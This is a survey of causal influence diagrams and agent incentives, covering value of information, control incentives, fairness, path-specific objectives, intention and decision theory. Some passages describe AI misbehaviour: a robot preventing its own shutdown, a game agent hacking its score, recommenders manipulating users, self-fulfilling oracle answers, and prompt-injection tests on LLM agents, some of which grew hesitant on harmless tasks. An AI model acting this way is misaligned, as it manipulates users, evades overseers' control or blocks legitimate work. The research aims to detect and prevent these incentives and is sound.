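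We can solve the second part first if its decisions, together with what the agent observes when making them, d-separate the bridge from the later utilities. If each part has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has 10 possible values, we have to check about 11,000 cases instead of a million. The bridge must include everything from the first part that matters later. For example, if spending a lot now makes the consumer harder to satisfy later, the bridge has to include c₁ as well as her savings.

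A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time, with the outputs of one period becoming the inputs of the next. Benthall and Lujan compare it with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. People usually solve a POMDP by assuming that the agent combines everything it has observed into up-to-date beliefs. In a structural causal decision process, the agent remembers only what the arrows carry forward, and it may have to pay to remember. For example, a consumer who cannot tell a permanent rise in income from a temporary one can pay for a more accurate memory of past income.

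Benthall and Lujan conclude that their models are more expressive than POMDPs. The difference may lie more in how people usually solve POMDPs than in what a POMDP can describe, because we can also look for a forgetful agent's best policy in a POMDP. But including the agent's memory in the diagram is useful because a modeller can see and change it there.

### Deciding what goes in the diagram

All these methods start from a finished diagram. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend 2026), the causal graph helps to decide where the utility nodes go. Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is in place:

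u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Vassend then proposes a mirror image of the ordinary Markov condition, in which direct effects do the screening off instead of direct causes. Once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, the value it adds should not depend on any other variable, except perhaps those that influence it. Suppose an antibiotic can relieve symptoms and cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. If we know whether the symptoms went away and whether the patient had a reaction, the risk factor should make no further difference to the value of giving the antibiotic.

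The condition requires that the graph include every shared effect of its variables. The diagram in the medical test example leaves out the patient's later health, which the disease and the treatment both influence. That is why treatment raises utility by 80 for an ill patient but lowers it by 10 for a healthy one. If treatment cures 90% of ill patients, good health is worth 100, and side effects lower utility by 10, we get the original utilities. For example, the utility for an ill patient who gets treatment is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

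Vassend's procedure creates a utility node for each variable that matters in itself and draws arrows to that node from the variable and its direct effects. In this example, health gets one utility node, and treatment gets another that has arrows from both treatment and health. The disease gets none because it matters only through health. If our causal assumptions change, we need to revise only the utility nodes of variables whose direct effects have changed.

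Vassend thinks the condition is often a requirement of rational choice. But someone might value a pair of vases more than the two separately, even if the vases do not affect each other. We could add a shared effect, such as the owner's pleasure in having the pair. But if we may add an effect to fit any preference, the condition rules nothing out until we agree on which effects there are.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, leave the drawing to a language model. Their method is for agents that use a language model to operate a phone or run code, and it has three steps:

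1. The model draws a causal influence diagram of its task, using functions that add nodes and arrows and check for mistakes such as loops.
2. A program turns the diagram into text and puts it in the agent's prompt, with instructions to consider the consequences of each action.
3. After each action, the model can update the diagram with what it has learned.

They tested four models from 2024 on three sets of tasks. One set, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which running the code would do harm. The agents refused this share of them:

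| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal Influence Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% |

Even with the diagrams, the harmful code achieved its purpose in 34% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

GPT-4o refused 80% of 35 risky phone tasks when its influence diagram was updated during the task, 54 percentage points more than with a safety prompt. Without updates it refused 37%, because many of the risks appeared partway through. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages turned out to be about planning a theft. Updating made almost no difference on RedCode-Exec, where the harmful code was there from the start.

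The diagrams roughly tripled the cost of each action. They also made some agents more hesitant about harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Ten further tasks included malicious instructions planted in what the agent would read. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with the diagrams and one with the safety prompt, while Qwen2.5-72B resisted three either way. Qwen and Gemini sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the planted instructions.

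The agents read these diagrams as descriptions of what might go wrong, rather than calculating an optimal policy from them. In one task, a user asked the agent to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. When its diagram included a utility node for privacy violation, the agent asked for the user's consent. When given the safety prompt instead, it noted that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message anyway. Hahm and colleagues did not compare the diagrams with a plain list of risks that the agent kept up to date, so the arrows may have contributed little.

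## What an agent has an incentive to observe and to control

The arrows matter more when we want to know which variables an agent would benefit from observing or influencing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four ways a variable can matter to an agent and show how to check for each using only the graph. Designers of a machine-learning system often know which variables influence which before they know any probabilities, so they can make these checks before training.

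### Four ways a variable can matter

The value of information of a variable X is how much more utility the agent could get by seeing X before choosing:

VoI(X) = V*(with an arrow from X to D) − V*(without it),

where D is the decision and V* is the expected utility of the best policy. In the medical example, the doctor's best policy is worth 90.2. If we delete the arrow from the test result to the treatment decision, the doctor can do no better than treat everyone, which is worth 87. The test is therefore worth 3.2. We can also ask about variables the agent does not see, as long as they are not effects of the decision. A doctor who could see the disease itself would treat only ill patients, which is worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. Seeing the disease would therefore add 3.8 to what the test provides.

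There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that changing X from outside would sometimes change the decision. Write D(ε) for the decision a policy produces when the background terms have the values ε, and D(x, ε) for the decision it produces after do(X = x). The policy responds to X if, for some x and some ε,

D(x, ε) ≠ D(ε).

The agent cannot revise the policy after the intervention. The doctor's best policy responds to the test result and, through it, to the disease, which the doctor never sees. If we made a healthy patient ill, the test would often turn positive, and the doctor would treat the patient.

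A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that determines it. In symbols,

max EU(π, g) > max EU(π),

where the left side allows the agent to choose both its policy π and a new function g for X, with the same direct causes as before. If the doctor could choose the rule for the disease, nobody would be ill, and treating nobody would be worth 100. If the doctor could choose the rule for the test result, the test would be perfect and the best policy would be worth 94.

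An instrumental control incentive concerns what the agent can achieve through the decision it actually has. Let X(d) be the value X would take if the agent chose d. Let U[X(d)] be the total utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's real choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there are an observation o that the agent might make and an alternative act d such that

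E(U[X(d)] | o) ≠ E(U | o).

Treatment cannot influence whether the patient had the disease or what the test showed, so the doctor has no such incentive on either. The doctor does have one on the patient's later health. In the version of the diagram that includes health, treatment cures 90% of ill patients, good health adds 100 to utility, and side effects subtract 10. After a positive result, treating has an expected utility of 83.4. If the patient's health turned out as it would have without treatment, but the side effects still occurred, the expected utility would be (27 × (−10) + 14 × 90)/41 = 24.1. Treatment therefore adds 59.3 by improving health and loses 10 through side effects, for a net advantage of 49.3 over not treating.

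### Reading incentives off a graph

An agent does not need an observation if its decision and other observations d-separate that observation from every utility node downstream of the decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends how many calories to eat. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the app cannot observe. It observes a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance based only on the step count. Once the app has the step count, the estimate adds no information, so we can delete the arrow from the estimate to the recommendation. Deleting every such arrow gives the reduced graph.

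| Concept | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|
| Value of information | If we add an arrow from X to the decision, X is not a needless observation |
| Response incentive | A directed path from X to the decision in the reduced graph |
| Value of control | A directed path from X to a utility node in the reduced graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X |

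A directed path follows the arrows forwards, but information can also travel backwards along an arrow, so a variable can be worth observing without being worth controlling. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, and the app could use them to improve its recommendation, but dirtying the clothes some other way would not make anyone fitter. A variable can also be worth controlling but not observing. A more skilful designer might have produced a more accurate tracker, but if the app already knows exactly how the tracker's software works, it gains nothing by learning who designed it.

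Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails a criterion, no model with that graph has the incentive. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't show that a particular model has one. For example, if the medical test detected only 60% of ill patients instead of 90%, the doctor would do best to treat everyone whatever the result. The test would then have no value, even though the graph is the same.

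The criterion for an instrumental control incentive is the easiest to prove. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent chooses, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change the utility. In either case there is no incentive, so the criterion is sound.

To prove completeness in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) take any graph with a path from the decision through X to a utility node and construct a model that has the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is always 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the utility would be 0.

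The criteria give only a yes or no, so we cannot use them to tell which of two incentives is stronger. They also describe optimal policies, but a system that has learned a poor policy may fail to use valuable information or pursue something its utility nodes do not reward.

### Resignations and broken sensors

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined only two kinds of incentive. An agent had an observation incentive for any variable with positive value of information, and an intervention incentive for any variable with positive value of control. Carey and colleagues pointed out that these definitions include things the agent cannot do. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so it would have an intervention incentive for the resignation even if none of its moves could cause it. A pilot would have an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the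 altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

Carey and colleagues therefore introduced the response incentive and the control incentive. Everitt and colleagues later renamed the latter the instrumental control incentive. The program has a control incentive on the resignation only if its moves can influence whether the opponent resigns. The pilot's decision has a response incentive on the altitude only if the altitude influences something the pilot can see.

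The older concepts are still useful when a diagram might have left something out. A poker player who would gain by seeing an opponent's cards may find a way to peek. In the video game *Super Mario*, certain sequences of button presses can make the game run arbitrary code, which a learning agent could in principle use to raise its score without playing. A designer who did not know this would draw no arrow from the agent's actions to the scoring system, and so would find no instrumental control incentive there. But the scoring system would still have value of control, which might prompt the designer to look for a missing arrow.

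Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper also applies the diagrams to question-answering systems. Suppose a system is rewarded for correct answers, and someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt. If investors trust the system, a "yes" may frighten them away and cause the bankruptcy. The diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers.

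Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove it, called a counterfactual oracle. After each question, a coin toss decides between two procedures:

- People read the answer, and the reward is zero whether or not the answer is right.
- Nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it turns out to be right.

The world doesn't affect the reward if people read the answer, and the answer doesn't affect the world if they don't, so neither procedure leaves a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward. Researchers still use these diagrams for related problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

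### When a response incentive signals unfairness

A university might train a model to predict applicants' grades as accurately as possible from their gender and high school. In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, race influences which high school people attend, high school influences their education, and education influences their grades, but gender influences none of these.

Gender is a needless observation here, so we delete its arrow to the prediction. We keep the arrow from high school because high school carries information about grades. The reduced graph therefore has a path from race through high school to the prediction, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender.

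Everitt and colleagues connect this to a definition of fairness by Kusner and colleagues. A predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if changing the attribute would not change the prediction. For a person with attribute a and observed features o,

P(D(a′) = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every prediction d and every alternative attribute a′. A model could be unfair about gender, because it can see gender, but an optimal model has no need to be. With a response incentive on race, on the other hand, every optimal model is counterfactually unfair, because some applicants would have gone to a different school if their race had been different.

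The university can remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the model, though this may make the predictions less accurate. Race would then have value of information, because a model with access to race, or to something correlated with it, could use it to predict grades. When the model has access to the high school, race has no value of information, because it doesn't improve the prediction of grades once the school is known. A designer who checked only for the incentive, or only for value of information, could therefore miss a problem.

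Some people would not call the influence through high school unfair. Carey and colleagues discuss a similar model that predicts car accidents from people's marital status and home address, where race influences the address. Critics of counterfactual fairness would accept race influencing the prediction through the address if the address is a reasonable basis for estimating accident risk.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that value of information can help to answer the same question about the Berkeley admissions figures. They imagine two universities that both consider which department an applicant chose. One wants to admit the right number of students to each department. The other secretly wants fewer women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. Gender influences admission through the choice of department in both cases, so both universities can have a response incentive on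 gender. But once they know the department, the first would gain nothing by learning an applicant's gender, while the second might. To make this distinction, we have to know what each university is trying to achieve, which is easier with a machine-learning system because its designers choose the objective.

### Changing users to get more clicks

A system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks can succeed either by showing people what they like or by changing what they like. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and both influence clicks. Because there is a path from posts through later opinions to clicks, there can be an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get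 more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

We can stop a user's opinions from influencing the reward, even though we cannot easily stop posts from influencing those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The user's later opinions then no longer affect the reward. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it should still show people posts that suit them.

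This works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the prediction model learned from people who had seen many posts, its predictions may include the effects of those posts on their opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on people who saw only one post each. They also warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable in the diagram acts as a proxy for it.

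Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this method. They call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy for deliberate action to harm it. People's political beliefs may be an example. An ordinary agent chooses the act a that maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z(a)),

where Z is the delicate part and Z(a) is what it would be like after a. A path-specific objective replaces this with

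U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is some default act. The agent then gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing Z. Predicting clicks from a fixed model of the user's opinions is a special case.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we would want, because the agent adapts to changes but doesn't cause them in order to benefit.

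An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random, and they changed faster when users saw the same topic more often, as happens when recommendations are accurate. The method makes an agent safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful, which is hard to prove.

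The objective also requires more causal knowledge than an ordinary choice, which requires only the probabilities of what follows from each act. The objective combines what would happen to one part of the world after act a with what would happen to another part after act ā, and nobody can carry out both acts in the same situation. Designing an agent to ignore a particular route to its goal may therefore require counterfactuals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, except for effects over a single step, experiments cannot determine the combined outcome without further assumptions. Designers can calculate it in a simulator, or approximate it by assuming that the delicate part stays as it is.

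### Intention

A doctor who treats a patient causes both better health and side effects, but intends only the better health. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define this difference causally in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

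In the formal version, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as it would be under π),

and no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition. The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons, none of them enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, but keep the money if only one of these benefits were available. The formal version also lets an agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

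The graphical criterion for intention, as for an instrumental control incentive, is a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility node. So agents intend the means to their goals as well as the goals. If a robot can fetch coffee only by preventing people from switching it off, and it succeeds in fetching the coffee, it intended to prevent them. The two concepts differ because an instrumental control incentive concerns how an optimal agent could gain or lose through a variable, while intention concerns why an agent chose its policy.

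An earlier definition of intention by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner allows an agent to intend something it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a recommender system whose reward depends on how long people watch. The best outcome for the system is that a user falls asleep with the app running, but the system cannot cause this. Under the earlier definition, the system intends people to keep watching only in cases where they fall asleep, while under the new one it intends this only in cases where its recommendations affect whether they do.

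Intention in this sense depends on the agent's own causal model, which outsiders usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent finds a best policy after every intervention and changes policy only when it gains from the change.

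In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player has to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did not run to the end when the coin was nearby.

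The test gave a less clear result with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. Woodward's conditions address this problem by requiring that an intervention not affect the result by some other route.

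### Can we infer incentives without causal assumptions?

Carey and colleagues cite Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), who argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. The paper studies how people respond to rules that classify them. Suppose a software company prefers to hire applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The rule leads applicants to improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but to game the system if good programmers merely tend to contribute more.

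Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always design rules that lead to improvement could also work out the direction of causation. Suppose we know which pairs of variables in a causal graph have an arrow between them, but not which way the arrows point. For a linked pair X and Y, we proceed as follows:

1. Imagine people who can change X for free but would pay too much to change anything else.
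2. Ask for a rule that would lead these people to raise the average value of Y.
3. If there is such a rule, the arrow runs from X to Y. If there is none, it runs from Y to X.

Repeating this for every pair gives the whole graph. The proof assumes that whenever X influences Y, some way of changing X would raise the average of Y. This assumption fails, for example, if Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero, because changing X then affects how widely Y varies but never its average.

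The theorem covers only methods that get every case right. A designer might succeed in a single case without knowing the causal structure, even by rewarding an effect of skill instead of a cause. Miller and colleagues show that this can work if improving a cause of skill along with the effect takes people less effort than changing the effect alone. The theorem also concerns creating incentives for other people, which is a different task from inferring the incentives an agent already has. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that most types of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model, but they list extending the theorem to other types as future work.

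A simple example is enough to support the claim for instrumental control incentives. Suppose a drug affects both fever and recovery, and a doctor cares only about recovery. A large randomised trial has established how often each combination of fever and recovery occurs with and without the drug. These figures are equally compatible with an arrow from fever to recovery and with one from recovery to fever. The doctor may have an incentive to control fever if it slows recovery, but not if it is only a sign that the patient has not recovered. The doctor can use the trial results to decide whether to give the drug, but not to determine which of these is true.

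The claim is weaker for value of information, which depends only on the probabilities. If we reverse the arrow between the disease and the test result in the medical example, the test is still worth 3.2. But if we read the reversed arrow causally, the response incentive on the disease disappears, because making a patient ill would no longer change the test result.

### Several decisions and several agents

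Most of these results are for a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply them to an agent that makes several. One is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but then we cannot say which step an incentive belongs to. The other is to study one decision and hold the rules for the others fixed, but a real agent might change those rules if it could see or control more.

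van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the criterion for value of information to several decisions. We again delete needless observations, but we have to keep checking, because deleting one arrow can make another needless. If the arrow from X to a decision survives, X is worth observing in at least one model with that graph. The proof requires that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. This is always true of an agent that remembers everything it saw and did, and of some that forget.

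The criterion does not cover the value of remembering one's own past choices. Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails twice and wins if the choices match. The arrow from the first choice to the second remains, but remembering the first choice has no value, because the agent can plan to choose heads both times. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) analyse a proposed criterion for agents that forget important things. They prove that some of its conditions are necessary, but leave open whether the others are.

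With several agents, having more information can leave you worse off, because an opponent who knows that you can see more may play more cautiously.

Actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning, pose a different problem. An actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic, which is trained to predict how much reward each action will bring. The actions influence the state of the environment, which influences the reward. If we treat the actor and the critic as two agents and apply the single-agent criterion to each, neither has an incentive to control the state. But the system as a whole behaves as if it had one, because the actor learns to choose actions that change the state in ways that increase reward.

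The detailed diagram misses the incentive because the reward affects the actor only through training. If the environment changed so that an action brought more reward, the critic would learn to score that action more highly, but no arrow in the diagram represents this learning. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) resolves this by proving that a simpler model without the critic is a valid summary of the detailed one. The simpler model has one agent whose utility is the reward, and it clearly shows the path from action through state to reward. Whether we find an incentive can therefore depend on which variables we include and what we count as an agent.

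## Models that include how an agent decides

Training an actor-critic system changes the critic's rule for scoring actions and the actor's rule for choosing them. To represent such changes in a diagram, we can give every variable a second node, called a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that produces the variable's value from its direct causes. The mechanism variable of a decision is the agent's policy.

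In the medical example, the test's mechanism variable specifies how often ill and healthy patients test positive. An arrow from this variable to the doctor's policy means that a doctor who knows the machine is broken will ignore its results. The existing arrow from the test result to the treatment represents only what the doctor sees with each patient.

Dawid drew diagrams with mechanism variables in 2002 but did not study arrows between them. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add these arrows and specify how each agent picks a policy given the other mechanisms, for example by maximising expected utility. Two agents' policies can depend on each other, so the arrows may form loops. A solution is a combination of policies in which each is a suitable response to the others, and there may be several solutions or none.

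### Before or after the policy

Hammond and colleagues put figures on the game in which workers decide whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to hire them:

- Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. The firm sees only whether they have a degree.
- A job is worth 5 to a worker. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2.
- The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

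In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, which gives workers 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. Suppose a lottery now sends half the workers to university, regardless of temperament, and keeps the rest out. What happens depends on when the firm finds out:

- If the firm has already chosen its policy, it still hires only graduates. Workers get 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.75 on average.
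- If the firm finds out first, it knows that half of each group is hard-working. Hiring someone is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and rejecting them −0.5, so it hires everyone. Workers get 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

In the model, the secret lottery replaces the worker's decision and leaves the firm's policy unchanged. Hammond and colleagues call this a *post-policy* intervention. The announced lottery, a *pre-policy* intervention, sets the worker's policy and thereby changes the firm's policy, an effect the model represents with an arrow from one to the other. Lucas's warning about economic policy applies to governments that treat a reform as post-policy when people will hear about it before deciding how to act.

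Some questions have more than one answer. In another equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. The firm never meets a graduate, so its policy for graduates could be anything. If someone secretly made all the workers go to university, they could get as much as 3.5 or as little as −1.5, depending on that policy.

### Newcomb's problem

A policy can also affect what other people do by letting them predict an act. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases and has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty.

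Evidential decision theory tells you to choose the act that would be the best news, so you calculate E(U | D = d), the expected utility given that you choose d:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory tells you to choose the act with the best effects, so you calculate E(U | do(D = d)). Your act cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the chance that it contains the million is p, then:

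- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) criticizes causal decision theory because its followers do badly in many problems of this kind. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists can reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to take one box, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes would still gain $1,000 by taking both. Both sides accept the same facts about the predictor and the boxes, so more data would not settle the dispute.

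### Acts and policies

A diagram with mechanism variables shows how the act and the prediction come to be correlated. Your policy produces your act and also influences the prediction through the predictor's rule. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use such diagrams to distinguish decision theories by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, and whether it does so on the act or on the policy.

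If you condition on the act, you learn about your policy and hence about the prediction. If you intervene on the act, you cut the arrow from your policy to the act, so the prediction stays as it was. If you intervene on the policy, both the act and the prediction change, and taking one box is worth $990,000 again. You can therefore reason causally throughout and still take one box, if you think of yourself as choosing a policy.

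Two further problems separate the theories. The first is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one of them if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing the money there. An agent who sees the million and chooses only an act has no reason to leave the $1,000. But an agent whose policy is to take both boxes seldom sees the million, and expects $11,000. An agent whose policy is to take only the million if it is there, and the $1,000 otherwise, expects $990,010.

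The predictor has to predict the agent's policy. If it had to predict the act itself, an agent could make every prediction wrong by taking one box when the million was missing and both boxes when it was there.

The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, a machine running the same program as you. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Changing the copy of the program inside you would not change the twin's copy, but if the program gave a different output wherever it ran, the twin's choice would change too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that agents should reason in the second way, by intervening on a logical fact about their decision function instead of a physical fact about their bodies.

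The table lists five of the theories that MacDermott and colleagues compare. Only agents who choose an act, rather than a policy, take account of what they have seen.

| What the agent does in its calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act (evidential) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the act (causal) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
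| Conditions on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on the policy wherever the program runs (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

### Does choosing well require causal beliefs?

The theories also need different information. An evidential decision theorist can watch similar people face the same decision and record how well each act turns out. A causal decision theorist needs to know what would happen if someone set the act from outside. A randomised trial could show this, as long as the predictor could not foresee who would receive which instruction. MacDermott and colleagues think the information functional decision theory needs is the hardest to get, because nobody can yet say how an agent would find out what follows from a change in a logical fact.

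Evidential decision theory therefore seems to show that people can choose without causal beliefs. But someone who applies it to the smoking table would count smoking as good news, which is the wrong answer if exercise influences smoking.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that a person who is deciding knows more about herself than the table records. If she already knows whether she exercises, she should look only at people like her in that respect, and their figures favour not smoking. This is right, but she needs figures for people who are like her in all the relevant ways. To judge which ways are relevant, she will usually need to know what else influences smoking and heart disease, so she needs Cartwright's list of causal factors. Her formula doesn't mention causal beliefs, but she usually needs them to choose the right numbers to put into it.

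Newcomb's problem is different because she could have perfect records of people just like her who faced the same predictor. In those records, people who took one box did better. If taking both boxes is the right choice, she needs more than the records, either a causal belief or Ramsey's rule that her present choice is no evidence about the past.

A related problem arises for an agent that learns as it acts. Suppose it is in one of two equally likely environments, and an expert would go left in one and right in the other. The agent doesn't know which it is in, so it tosses a coin and goes left. If it treated this as the act of an expert, it would conclude that it was in the first environment. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) derives a rule that avoids this mistake. The agent treats its past acts as interventions and learns only from what it observes afterwards:

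P(m | a, o) ∝ P(o | m, a) P(m),

where m is the environment, a the act and o the observation. Ordinary conditioning would include another factor, P(a | m), for how likely the act was in each environment. An agent with an accurate model of itself could reach the same result by ordinary conditioning, because a coin toss is equally likely to come up left in both. But to have that model, it must know that the environment did not influence the toss.

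### Finding agents by experiment

In the models so far, the modeller decides which variables are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to find this out by experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

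Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

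| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of slipping | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right | If it tries to go left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 90% | 75% | 30% | 70% | Left |

The mouse has to be able to find out about these changes. We can imagine putting it in the squares many times, with each change lasting long enough for it to learn. By contrast, an intervention on an ordinary variable would affect a single trial after the mouse had finished learning.

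Starting from unlabelled variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, the procedure goes as follows:

1. *Find the arrows.* Take two variables or mechanism variables, hold everything else fixed, and change one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow. The mouse's policy responds to the slipperiness of the ice and to the rule for where the cheese is, so both mechanisms get arrows to the policy.
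2. *Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake.* Cut each variable off from its effects and repeat the test. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its policy stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the policy still responds to the rule for the cheese.
3. *Check that the policy responds because of what the choice achieves.* Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The policy now stops responding to the cheese, since nothing the mouse chooses makes a difference.
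4. *Label the nodes.* An arrow that passes both checks is *terminal*. The variable whose mechanism it leaves is a utility, and the variable whose mechanism it enters is a decision. Everything else is a chance variable.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the right diagram under several assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that the experimenter can give each variable any rule. They also assume that agents do not switch between equally good policies for no reason.

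The procedure can still fail in some games. If a person and a robot share a utility, it merges them into one agent. It also misses an agent whose act affects only someone else's utility, even if that person's response affects the agent in return.

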